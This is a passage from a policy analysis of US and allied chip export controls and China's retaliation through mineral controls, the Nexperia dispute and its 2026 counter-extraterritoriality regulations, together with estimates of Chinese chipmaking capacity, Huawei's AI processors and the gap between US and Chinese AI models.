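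On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS published its package on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, China announced export controls explicitly aimed at the United States. It banned exports of all dual-use goods to American military users. It also said it would generally refuse exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to any buyer in the United States, and would check buyers of graphite more strictly, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Anyone in a third country who passed these goods on to American buyers would also be liable.

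On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of the 17 rare earth metals. The seven included dysprosium and terbium, which magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles need to withstand heat. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply of rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

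On 9 October 2025 China announced controls on five more rare earths, on processing equipment and on some battery materials. It also claimed jurisdiction over certain goods that foreign factories made. A magnet or other listed product from abroad would need a Chinese licence if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of its value. For a German magnet assembly worth $10,000, the threshold would be

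0.1% × $10,000 = $10.

The usual American de minimis threshold of 25% would be $2,500 for an item worth $10,000. Another provision resembled the foreign direct product rule because it covered goods that foreign companies made with Chinese rare earth technology.

China also planned to review applications case by case if the materials were for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or finer, memory chips with 256 or more layers, or the machines that make these chips. That would have given Chinese officials some say over supplies to TSMC, Samsung and ASML. The 0.1% rule was due to start on 1 December 2025, but China suspended it before then.

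### The truce with Washington

Ten days before China's October announcement, BIS issued its Affiliates Rule. Until then, a subsidiary of a company on the Entity List generally escaped the restrictions unless BIS listed it too. According to the Federal Register, the new rule automatically covered any company in which listed companies together held at least 50%. If one listed company owned 30% of a business and another owned 25%, exports to that business would need the same licences as exports to its owners.

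Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October 2025, and each government agreed to suspend its newest measure for a year. Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* links the American suspension to China's decision to pause its October controls. China also suspended its general ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The National Law Review reports that China would issue general licences for these metals, rare earths and graphite to American users and their suppliers around the world.

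On 9 November 2026, both governments extended the truce by two months. China's pause on the October rare earth controls runs to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The American suspension ends on the same day under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Two weeks later, China extended its suspension of the metals ban to 27 January.

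China never suspended its April 2025 licensing requirement for seven rare earths or its ban on sales to American military users. It can therefore still delay or refuse many shipments without ending the truce.

### The Nexperia dispute

China put its most direct pressure on an allied government in a dispute over Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen, the Netherlands. Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips for cars and household electronics, far less advanced than those covered by the chip controls. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been on the Entity List since December 2024, so the Affiliates Rule extended the list's restrictions to Nexperia.

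On 30 September 2025, the day after that rule took effect, the Dutch economics minister invoked the Goods Availability Act for the first time since 1952. The order allowed him to block or reverse decisions at Nexperia (Dutch government, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*, 2025). The government accused Nexperia's chief executive of improperly transferring money, technology and knowledge to a foreign entity. In a separate case brought by members of Nexperia's board, an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive and placed all but one of the company's shares under a trustee.

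CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* attributes the Dutch intervention partly to American pressure over the Affiliates Rule. The Dutch government has denied acting under such pressure, but said it had been trying to get Nexperia exempted from the rule.

China responded within days by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. Nexperia made many of its wafers in Europe but sent them to Dongguan in southern China for packaging and testing. About 70% of its shipments came from the Dongguan plant, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. Carmakers warned that they were running low on chips, and Honda had to shut a Mexican factory that made its HR-V, according to AP's *Dutch government says it's relinquishing control of Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia* (2025).

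China promised in its deal with Washington to let the exports resume. On 19 November the Dutch minister, Vincent Karremans, suspended his order. He called China's steps to restore supply "a show of goodwill" (Dutch government, 2025).

Wingtech did not get Nexperia back, because the court's measures remained in place. In November 2026 Nexperia claimed $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and others, accusing them of building a separate supply chain in China. Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026) reports Wingtech's reply that the court-appointed managers had discriminated against Chinese investors. By then the managers were looking for investors to take a majority or minority stake, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

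The case is an imperfect guide to how China would respond to a new chip control, because the Dutch had intervened in a company rather than restricted an export. But it showed other governments that China could stop car factories on another continent by withholding ordinary parts.

### The regulations of April 2026

China also made it riskier for companies to obey foreign controls. On 13 April 2026 the State Council published its Regulations on Countering Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction by Foreign States, which took effect immediately. They are stronger than the rules against foreign laws that the Commerce Ministry issued in 2021. Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”* translates all 20 articles of the new regulations.

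Article 6 gives the decision on whether a foreign measure is improper to the State Council's department for the rule of law, working with other agencies. White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* identifies this department as the Ministry of Justice. It must consider:

- whether the measure violates international law and basic norms of international relations;
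- whether the conduct has an appropriate connection with the country claiming jurisdiction;
- whether the measure endangers China's interests or harms the rights of its citizens and organisations;
- any other relevant factors.

Companies can ask the ministry to examine a measure. The text does not require a court to approve the finding.

No organisation or individual may carry out an improper measure or help carry one out. 郑, 应 and colleagues (2026), in *中国关于不当域外管辖的规定*, a law firm's guide for foreign banks, read this ban as covering companies both inside and outside China. The ministry "may" announce its finding, but the sentence that imposes the ban does not mention an announcement, so a company could conceivably break the ban before it knew of any finding.

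The penalties depend on what the company has done:

| Conduct | Possible consequences |
|---|---|
| carrying out an improper measure or helping to do so | inspections, interviews and orders to change course; lawsuits by Chinese citizens or organisations for compensation |
| violating a prohibition order, which forbids compliance with a foreign measure | exclusion from public procurement and from trade with China; limits on data transfers and travel; fines |
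| promoting an improper measure or taking part in it, for foreign organisations and individuals | a place on the Malicious Entity List, with frozen assets, visa bans, fines, and bans on trade, investment and dealings with Chinese companies |

Chinese officials can extend the measures against a listed company to other companies it controls. The regulations set no maximum fine and allow criminal prosecution. A company facing countermeasures can ask officials to lift them, for example after changing its conduct.

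The ministry first used the regulations against the European Union. In May 2026 it declared an EU investigation of Nuctech, a maker of security scanners, improper, and in August it did the same with EU demands for information about the retailer JD.com, according to Xinhua's *China to bolster opening up with better legal framework for foreign-related affairs* (2026). Xinhua's *司法部发布公告 认定欧盟相关做法构成不当域外管辖* (2026) reproduces the JD.com announcement, which is three sentences long and gives no detailed reasons. The Commerce Ministry also issued its first blocking order against American sanctions, according to Reed Smith. None of these decisions concerned chip controls, so companies still have to guess how China would apply the regulations to such controls.

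### A Dutch toolmaker between two laws

Just Security warns that the regulations could subject ASML to conflicting legal duties. The Dutch exemption from the American equipment rules makes this less likely, but the exemption covers only shipments from exempt countries.

Suppose a Dutch toolmaker has sold an older immersion lithography machine, stored in Taiwan, to a Chinese chipmaker marked with Footnote 5 on the Entity List. The toolmaker needs an American licence, and BIS refuses to grant one. The Dutch order covers only exports from the Netherlands. Suppose also that Taiwan would allow the shipment.

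If the toolmaker delivers the machine, it breaks American law and faces fines. The United States could also add it to the Entity List, which could cut off its supply of American parts. That would be disastrous for ASML, which makes the light sources for its machines in San Diego.

If the toolmaker refuses to deliver and the Ministry of Justice finds the American rule improper, the Chinese buyer can sue for compensation in a Chinese court. White & Case warns that a foreign company may not be able to cite its duties under the foreign rule to justify suspending or ending the contract. The ministry can then order the toolmaker not to comply with the American rule, and if the toolmaker still refuses to deliver, officials can fine it or restrict its trade with China.

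Under Article 6, only Chinese citizens and organisations can apply for permission to obey the foreign rule, so the Dutch parent company apparently cannot. Its Chinese subsidiary might qualify, but the subsidiary did not sell the machine.

If US and Chinese rules conflicted, ASML would almost certainly follow the US rules. China provided 27% of the company's revenue in 2025, according to CSIS, but losing American parts could halt production for every customer. A Chinese ban on trade with ASML would also hurt China's own chipmakers, which depend on the company for machines and servicing. Beijing is therefore more likely to use compensation claims, fines and pressure on local staff, which would do China less harm than a full ban.

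The toolmaker would be better off if the Dutch government itself forbade the sale. Just Security argues that matching allied controls would remove China's basis for using the regulations against foreign companies. That is probably right about the regulations, since a country that controls exports from its own territory is not claiming jurisdiction abroad. But China has other laws it could use.

Wingtech is seeking 8 billion yuan (about $1.1 billion) from Nexperia and others, which it accuses of carrying out "discriminatory restrictive measures" by the Dutch side, according to *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (Zhang, 2026). China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 allows such claims even if the foreign measure applies only within the country that imposed it. Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) reports that a second set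 of Chinese regulations, from the spring of 2026, gives the government more tools against foreign export controls and "discriminatory de-risking".

### China's case against the controls

In Article 3 of the regulations, China says it "opposes hegemonism and power politics" and any interference in its internal affairs (Xinhua, *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial*, 2026). It claims a right to respond when foreign measures violate international law and endanger its "national sovereignty, security, and development interests". Official commentary presents the regulations as defensive, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *China's New Countermeasures Regulation*. China had filed a complaint against the American chip controls at the World Trade Organization in December 2022.

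Chinese commentators defend the mineral controls on security grounds too. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an academy under the Commerce Ministry, told Global Times that the controls safeguard national security and help prevent greater instability in the world.

China's legal argument is strongest against the foreign direct product rule, which can apply to a Dutch machine because of a single chip inside it. The Dutch cabinet objected on sovereignty grounds when members of Congress proposed extending the rule to more Dutch machines. China's argument is much weaker against Japan's and the Netherlands' own controls, because every state, including China, regulates exports from its own territory.

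China has also adopted the kind of extraterritorial jurisdiction it condemns. Its October 2025 controls would have applied to foreign products containing tiny amounts of Chinese material. Article 4 of the regulations extends jurisdiction to conduct abroad that has an appropriate connection with China. CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, calls this the first express statement of such a power. Chinese officials can reply that Article 4 allows such jurisdiction on the basis of reciprocity, but that argument defends retaliation without showing that extraterritorial claims are unlawful.

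### What governments did after China retaliated

The dates make it possible to compare each Chinese step with the decisions that followed:

| American or Dutch step | Chinese response | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch equipment order, June 2023 | licences for gallium and germanium, announced in July | the order took effect in September, and the Dutch extended it in 2024 and 2025 |
| American rules on equipment and HBM, December 2024 | ban on selling several minerals to the United States | Washington kept the rules |
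| American tariffs, April 2025 | licences for seven rare earths | Washington lowered tariffs in May and lifted new limits on chip design software in July |
| Affiliates Rule, September 2025 | wider rare earth controls in October | both governments suspended their measures in November |
| Dutch order on Nexperia, September 2025 | export ban on Nexperia's Chinese plants in October | the Dutch suspended the order in November |

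No allied government withdrew its equipment rules in response to the early mineral controls. Fourteen partners had adopted controls on new technologies by December 2024, and Taiwan listed Huawei and SMIC two months after China began requiring licenses for rare earth exports.

Rare earths had a clearer effect on Washington. The United States restricted chip design software in May 2025 and dropped the restriction on 2 July, after China agreed to speed up rare earth exports. Commerce Secretary Lutnick linked the July decision to allow H20 sales to the rare earth negotiations. The suspension of the Affiliates Rule is the clearest case, since the two governments now renew their suspensions on the same day.

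Even so, China has not won a general halt to new controls. BIS released its rule on data centres on 16 November 2026, a week after extending the truce. China's threat of retaliation has protected it from some American measures, mostly recent ones, but the main chip and equipment controls remain in place.

The effect on allies is harder to measure, because a government that decides against a new control rarely announces it. CSIS describes how the Dutch and Japanese governments tried to restrict toolmakers discreetly to limit Chinese retaliation. Fear of retaliation may also have kept both governments from going further.

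The Nexperia dispute gave them another reason for caution. The Dutch government credited the deal between Washington and Beijing with allowing chip exports to resume, so European carmakers had depended on a negotiation that did not include the Netherlands. None of the seven features of the proposed regime would oblige its members to help one another against such retaliation.

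## What the controls did to Chinese chipmaking and AI by 2026

The United States and its allies risked Chinese retaliation to keep China from getting advanced chips and the machines that make them. By late 2026 Chinese factories were still making advanced chips, but by a slow and costly method and in far smaller numbers than TSMC. The shortfall is easier to measure than to explain, because nobody can observe how many chips China would have made without the controls.

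### Seven-nanometre chips without EUV

SMIC was shipping its first 7-nanometre-class chips by the summer of 2022, before the October rules. Huawei resumed making its own flagship phone processors in 2023 using a second version of the process, N+2. SMIC uses a third version, N+3, to make Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor.

Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, used an electron microscope to measure thin slices of the Kirin 9030, which is made on SMIC's N+3 process. They compared it with a cheap phone chip made on N6, a process of the same class from TSMC, which can buy any machine it wants. N+3 fits 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre, about 5% more than N6's 107.7 million.

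SMIC pays for this density in extra steps. The smallest feature an immersion machine can print in one exposure is 35.7 nanometres, by the formula in the Dutch order. A line and the gap beside it both need that width, so the pitch (the distance from one line to the next) cannot fall below about 71 nanometres. Chipmakers get around the limit by coating the sides of each printed line and then removing the line itself, which leaves two thin lines in its place:

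- one exposure: 2 × 35.7 ≈ 71 nanometres
- after one doubling: 71 ÷ 2 ≈ 36 nanometres
- after two doublings: 71 ÷ 4 ≈ 18 nanometres

The finest wires in N+3 have a pitch of 32.5 nanometres, which is just too fine for one doubling, so SMIC needs two. The wires in N6 have a pitch of about 40 nanometres and need only one.

Transistor density is also a poor guide to how well a chip runs. Huawei's fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores draws 1 watt and is 20% faster on whole-number arithmetic. Apple's core therefore does 1.2 × 4.5 = 5.4 times as much work per watt. Manufacturing accounts for only part of this gap, since Apple's core designs are also better. Overall, the Kirin 9030 performs about as well as the chips in leading Android phones did three years earlier.

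The teardown covers a few slices of one type of phone chip and cannot show how many chips fail. *SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, from the rival laboratory TechInsights, puts N+3 well short of the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. A TechInsights analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware expects "significant yield challenges" but gives no figure for yield, the share of chips that work.

Ahmad and Wagner think that without EUV, SMIC could match the density of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which dates from 2020. They find each necessary step plausible, but expect combining them to take longer, cost more and leave less room for error than the move to N+3.

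By McGuire's count in *Protecting the Foundation* (2025), China was two generations behind the leaders in 2019 and three behind in late 2025, or five behind counting only chips it can make without a capacity shortage. McGuire helped write American export controls and wants stricter ones, and such counts depend on what qualifies as a generation. The teardown still supports the main point, because N6 itself is several generations old.

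### Yields and volumes

SMIC does not publish its advanced capacity or yields, so the available figures are outside estimates. SemiAnalysis estimated SMIC's capacity for chips at 7 nanometres and finer to be 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that nearly 40% of the dies for Huawei's Ascend AI processors worked, about twice the share a year earlier.

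These figures allow a rough check on Huawei's plans. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* relays a Bloomberg report that Huawei wanted to make about 600,000 of its 910C processors in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend range. A 910C contains two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. A standard wafer has room for roughly 80 of them, of which about 32 work at a yield of 40%:

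1,600,000 ÷ 32 = 50,000 wafers a year, or about 4,200 a month.

That is 7% of the capacity SemiAnalysis expected for 2026. Even if the yield were only 20%, Huawei would need 14%.

Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, nevertheless say that SMIC's limited 7-nanometre capacity constrains China's bid to replace Nvidia more immediately than chip design does. Both accounts may be right if Huawei gets its wafers first and the other designers compete for the rest, with phone chips taking a large share. Alternatively, SemiAnalysis may have overestimated the capacity.

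Output may also be spreading beyond SMIC. According to Ahmad and Wagner, the government has directed SMIC to license its N+2 and N+3 processes to its competitor Hua Hong. Controls on named factories become less effective as other factories adopt the same processes.

SMIC's accounts are a poor guide to the effects of the controls. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that the company used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026, raised prices and nearly tripled its profit. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $3.19 billion, 90.8% of it from China. But the AI-related products that SMIC's co-chief executive named were power, memory and controller chips, which older factories can make.

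SMIC's total capacity at the end of September was about 1.12 million wafers a month, counted as if all were eight inches across. In the twelve-inch wafers that advanced factories use, this is

1,120,000 × (8 ÷ 12)² ≈ 498,000.

If the estimate of 60,000 advanced wafers is right, they make up about 12% of the total.

### Chinese toolmakers

According to McGuire, Chinese companies supplied 14% of the chipmaking equipment sold in China in 2023 and 3.2% of that sold worldwide, and the share had more than doubled since 2020. He thinks a factory with only Chinese machines could make 90-nanometre chips, which first went on sale in 2004.

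Chinese suppliers' share varies widely by type of tool. Industry estimates usually put it highest in cleaning and in stripping off used resist, lower in etching and deposition, and close to zero in lithography and inspection. The estimates differ too much on exact percentages to support a finer ranking.

*Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, judges Chinese etching and deposition tools to be at or near the level that advanced chips require. The tools may process fewer wafers an hour, and their makers would struggle to replace a whole fleet of Japanese machines quickly. McGuire had written that five American, Dutch and Japanese firms held the entire market for advanced etching and deposition tools. The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because a machine can work well before factories buy it in significant numbers.

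China is further behind in lithography, though it is making progress. Li (2026) reported in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that China began producing its own immersion machines in July 2026, and expected limited commercial use to follow. The machines still have to be shown to work in customers' factories. Three months later Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, recalled an earlier Chinese announcement about a machine that used the same 193-nanometre light and said he had yet to hear of that machine being used in mass production.

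Ahn was speaking to Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, about a newer claim by the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex. The company had shown a prototype EUV light source that it said had 90% Chinese components, and promised a commercial version in three to five years. The prototype delivers 15 watts, according to Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*. ASML's production machines have had sources of about 250 watts since the late 2010s, and the newest have about twice that.

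Power matters because each wafer needs a fixed dose of light. A machine that exposes 125 wafers an hour with 250 watts would manage roughly

125 × 15 ÷ 250 = 7.5

with 15 watts, too few for a commercial factory. The light source is also only one part of the machine, which needs mirrors polished almost to the atom and a stage that moves the wafer with matching precision.

A state-backed project is trying to build a complete EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not made working chips. The government wanted it to do so by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. The experts Jo interviewed doubt that China can build a viable machine within ten years. They suspect that developers publicise prototypes partly to attract funds and to persuade Washington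 that the controls are pointless.

### High-bandwidth memory

Memory may limit Huawei more than wafers do. Each 910C needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so 600,000 chips would need 4.8 million stacks. Since December 2024, American rules have kept Samsung, SK hynix and Micron from selling these stacks to Chinese companies.

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, calls HBM the limiting factor for Huawei in the near term. It estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, including processors that use stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM or slower substitutes. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. If so, most of Huawei's 2026 output depends on foreign HBM or slower memory.

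CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, is the main hope for a domestic supply. Ahmad and Wagner took phones apart and found that some contained CXMT memory packaged in November 2025. Other phones in the same series used Samsung chips of a generation that Samsung had made in volume since 2022. The CXMT memory's density was about that of the generation before it. CXMT began mass production of its next DRAM generation in September 2026, according to *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026).

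To make HBM, a manufacturer needs good DRAM and must also thin the chips, drill thousands of vertical connections through them and stack them without spoiling any, since one bad layer can ruin the stack. All DRAM makers outside the three leaders, including CXMT, together earned 12.9% of world DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which puts a loose upper limit on CXMT's progress.

### Huawei's processors against Nvidia's

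The table gives the total processing performance (TPP) of each company's processors, calculated from published specifications or, for the 910C, from analysts' figures. Huawei announced the specifications of the 950DT and 960 in September 2025.

| Processor | Date | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2025 | about 12,500 | 3,200 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | planned for late 2026 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
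| Huawei Ascend 960 | first planned for late 2027 | 16,000 | 9,600 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 60,000 | 8,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin | planned for late 2026 | 140,000 | 22,000 |

McGuire wrote in November 2025 that China's best AI chip had 20% of the processing power of the best American one, which is close to the ratio of Huawei's 910C to Nvidia's B300. He expected that figure to fall to 4% by the end of 2027. Under Huawei's plans, the 960 would by then be competing with Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, whose announced 4-bit computing speed was 25 times that of the 960. Part of that difference comes from packaging, because Rubin Ultra combines four large dies in one product.

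The 950DT has a lower TPP than the 910C but faster memory, so, like Nvidia's H20, it is better suited to answering users' questions than to training. Huawei has since brought a version of the 960 forward by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027. If Huawei keeps to that date and doesn't change the specifications, the 960 will have about 11% of the TPP of the Rubin processors on sale at the time. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030.

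Huawei makes up for weaker processors by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of its 910C processors and reaches about 300 million billion 16-bit operations a second, compared with 180 million billion for a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 processors. It uses almost four times as much electricity as the Nvidia rack. The energy bill may be tolerable because China has plenty of power, but Huawei is short of processors, and the system uses more than five times as many.

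The sales figures for Huawei's Ascend processors in 2024 and 2025 overstate how many chips Chinese factories could make. SemiAnalysis estimated shipments of 507,000 in 2024 and projected 805,000 for 2025, according to The Decoder. Many of these used dies made by TSMC, and Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million such dies by getting around the controls. SemiAnalysis expected the stock to run out within nine months, so output in 2026 and 2027 will be a better measure of Chinese manufacturing than output in any earlier year.

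### Computing power by country

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 large AI systems. In March 2025 the United States had about 75% of their combined performance and China about 15%. The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, and Chinese owners may have disclosed less than American ones, so the figure for China could easily be too low.

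The share of new capacity located in China has probably been smaller since then. Huawei and the other Chinese designers depend on the same limited factories, and approved H200 sales were small. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) reports that Nvidia's shipments of that generation to China had stopped by late November. The other sources are smuggled processors and processors rented abroad.

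Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smuggling is hard to verify.

Court cases confirm that the trade is large but cover only part of it. In December 2025 prosecutors in Texas announced that the company Hao Global and its owner had pleaded guilty over exports and attempted exports of at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 to 6,000 processors. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with diverting servers to China. The indictment concerned sales of about $2.5 billion to a company in South-East Asia. In 2025 Singapore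 had charged three men with fraud over servers worth about $390 million.

Renting is easier to trace because the data centre doesn't move and the contracts are legal. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned to use about 36,000 B200 processors in Malaysia through a cloud company. That is more than a hundred times the size at which the American remote-access rule, issued in November 2026, now requires a licence.

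TPP gives a rough common measure for these sources:

| Source of computing power | Processors | Combined TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's reported target for the 910C in 2026 | 600,000 | 7.5 billion |
| central estimate of smuggling in 2024, if all were H100s | 140,000 | 2.2 billion |
| ByteDance's reported plan in Malaysia | 36,000 B200s | 1.3 billion |

The smuggling figure is too high to the extent that the chips were older or weaker than the H100. Even so, a single rental plan equals about a sixth of Huawei's target for its main processor. How much the chip controls limit Chinese developers therefore depends heavily on their access to computing power abroad.

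### The gap between models

Chinese AI models trail American models by less than Chinese chips trail American chips. In January 2026, Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines results from many benchmarks, showed that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in the spring of 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier.

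The published evidence for late 2026 is mostly forecasts. Tao, writing in the Global Times, relays a CNBC report of 29 November that tighter access to Nvidia's chips, together with limits on distillation (training one model on the answers of another), could widen the gap between American and Chinese AI through 2027. Tao also quotes Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms analyst, who agreed that the gap "could persist for quite some time" and blamed the cost of large training clusters. Xiang thought China could still match or beat the United States at making useful AI cheap. Because the Global Times is state-owned, his admission that the gap could persist carries more weight than his claim about cheap AI.

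Several things weaken the link between these gaps and the chip controls. American companies hold back some of their strongest models, so release dates can make the American lead look shorter than it is. Distillation lets a Chinese developer benefit from computing power that an American company paid for. Some leading Chinese models were also trained on chips that the controls did not initially cover. CSIS notes that DeepSeek trained R1, the model that shook American share prices in January 2025, on H800s, which were legal to export to China until October 2023.

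A company with too few processors may train a good model but then be unable to serve it to many users or run enough experiments for the next one, and benchmark scores mostly don't measure these limits.

### What studies of companies have found

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, provides the best evidence on the costs to American suppliers. It covers all 732 Chinese organisations that BIS had put on the Entity List or two related lists. Using a commercial database of suppliers and customers, it compares American companies that had a listed customer with similar companies that sold to China but had no listed customers.

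Around the announcement and over the next 20 trading days, share prices of the affected suppliers fell 2.5% more than general market movements would explain. The suppliers lost an average of $857 million in market value each, or about $130 billion across all 156 in the sample. Over the following three years, their revenue fell by 8.6% and their workforce by 6.6% relative to the comparison group. Their capital spending did not fall significantly, which is some evidence against the fear that lost sales will reduce funding for American research, though capital spending is an imperfect measure of research.

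The suppliers also pulled back from Chinese customers that BIS had not listed. They ended relationships with them 50 to 75% more often and formed 60 to 68% fewer new ones in China. They found no replacement customers at home or in allied countries. In a later paper, Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli found that American mutual funds holding more of the suppliers' shares had lower and more volatile returns.

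The listed Chinese companies formed more relationships with Chinese suppliers, but their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Their existing suppliers outside the United States gained revenue through backfilling, and the gain was larger for suppliers in countries allied with the United States. The measured rise in those suppliers' profits was too uncertain to count as a finding.

The study is limited as evidence on the chip controls because its share price data end in 2022, many of its listed companies are in telecommunications or transport, and it measures the effects of listing particular buyers, not of countrywide rules on chips and machines. The $130 billion reflects what investors expected within a few weeks of each announcement, not a measured loss of sales. A comparison between suppliers also cannot show whether the United States became more secure.

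Evidence on Chinese innovation is thinner. *Mapping US-China Technology Decoupling*, a 2024 article by Pengfei Han, Wei Jiang and Danqing Mei, measured how far each country's technology depends on the other's. According to Crosignani and colleagues, it found that American export controls encouraged Chinese innovation that relies less on American technology. That result comes too early to cover most of the chip controls. Patents and new suppliers are also better evidence of where companies direct their effort than of whether a Chinese machine works as well as the one it replaces.

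### Two readings of the figures

McGuire argues that the controls hold China back. If so, Chinese factories will fall further behind the leaders, Chinese AI chips will stay scarce and weak, and Chinese companies will go to great trouble to get foreign ones. Chinese state media argue that the controls speed up China's self-reliance, and CSIS has made part of the same argument. If this view is right, Chinese customers will switch to Chinese suppliers, those suppliers will improve faster with the extra money and experience, and the switch will outlast any easing of the rules. Analysts quoted in Ma's report on SMIC's results call the switch irreversible.

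| Figure | Controls hold China back | Controls speed self-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| gap in chip processes: two generations in 2019, three in 2025 | fits | does not fit so far |
| N+3 as dense as TSMC's N6, without EUV | fits its cost and low efficiency | fits |
| Huawei's output below 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 | fits | does not fit so far |
| Chinese toolmakers' home share more than doubled from 2020 to 2023, to 14% | fits the low level | fits the growth |
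| listed companies turn to Chinese suppliers | neutral | fits |
| smuggling and rental on a large scale | fits | does not fit |
| models seven to eight months behind | fits weakly | fits weakly |

Much of the disagreement arises because the first reading concerns how far China is from the frontier, while the second concerns how much of its own needs China meets. Both can increase at the same time, and the figures suggest that they have. For example, a Chinese factory that replaces an American etching machine with a slightly worse Chinese one becomes more self-reliant but less productive.

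The readings conflict over the long run. If the second is right in its strong form, China will eventually make better chips than it would have made without the controls, and the United States will have lost its customers for nothing. The figures up to 2026 do not support that. China was already spending heavily on its own industry in 2014, so the controls did not cause all of the growth since 2022, and the parts of the industry that matter most for AI remain far behind. But both readings predict a lag in the early years, including 2026. Progress on Chinese HBM and immersion machines will be a better test, because HBM supply now limits Huawei's output and Chinese immersion machines would end SMIC's dependence on ASML.

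In AI, the first reading fits hardware much better than it fits models. The controls have made computing power scarce in China, but the gap in models, at seven or eight months, is small for a country with so much less computing power. Ahmad and Wagner add that chips good enough for phones, networks and running finished models can matter strategically even if they don't match TSMC's.

### Why the allies' part is hard to isolate

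None of these figures separates the effect of the Japanese and Dutch controls from that of the American rules. The measures overlap, BIS had already put SMIC on the Entity List in 2020, and Chinese chipmakers stockpiled machines before the allied rules took effect. According to Tom's Hardware, SMIC developed its latest process, N+3, with equipment bought before 2022 and some Chinese tools, so the density of N+3 is almost no guide to the effect of the 2023 rules. That effect would appear first as a limit on how much capacity SMIC can add.

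If a planned production line lacks both an American deposition machine and a Dutch scanner, either gap alone would stop it. An analyst could therefore attribute the whole effect to either government, or say that each control made no difference because the other would have stopped the line anyway. The governments also did not act independently, since Washington pressed for the allied rules and at times claimed jurisdiction over the same Dutch machines.

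Two comparisons help somewhat, the first of them by type of tool. No American company makes the lithography scanners that advanced factories use, so when China cannot buy one, either the Dutch or Japanese government has withheld it or Washington has blocked it through its rules on foreign goods. The lack of EUV is the main reason SMIC has to double its patterns twice. But EUV machines were already on the Wassenaar list, and the Dutch refused to license them four years before the understanding of 2023. The most damaging single restriction was therefore a Dutch decision, made under American pressure, about a traditionally controlled item, and did not result from the new plurilateral controls.

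The second comparison is by customer. A congressional investigation that McGuire cites found that, between 2022 and 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese companies that American toolmakers could not supply, while their total revenue from China grew by only 50%. Some of this growth came from stockpiling and late delivery of old orders, but the difference between the two rates still suggests that sales moved to allied firms where the American rules were stricter, as one would expect from the New York Fed study. The comparison measures sales that the allies' controls still allowed, which are easier to count than those they prevented.

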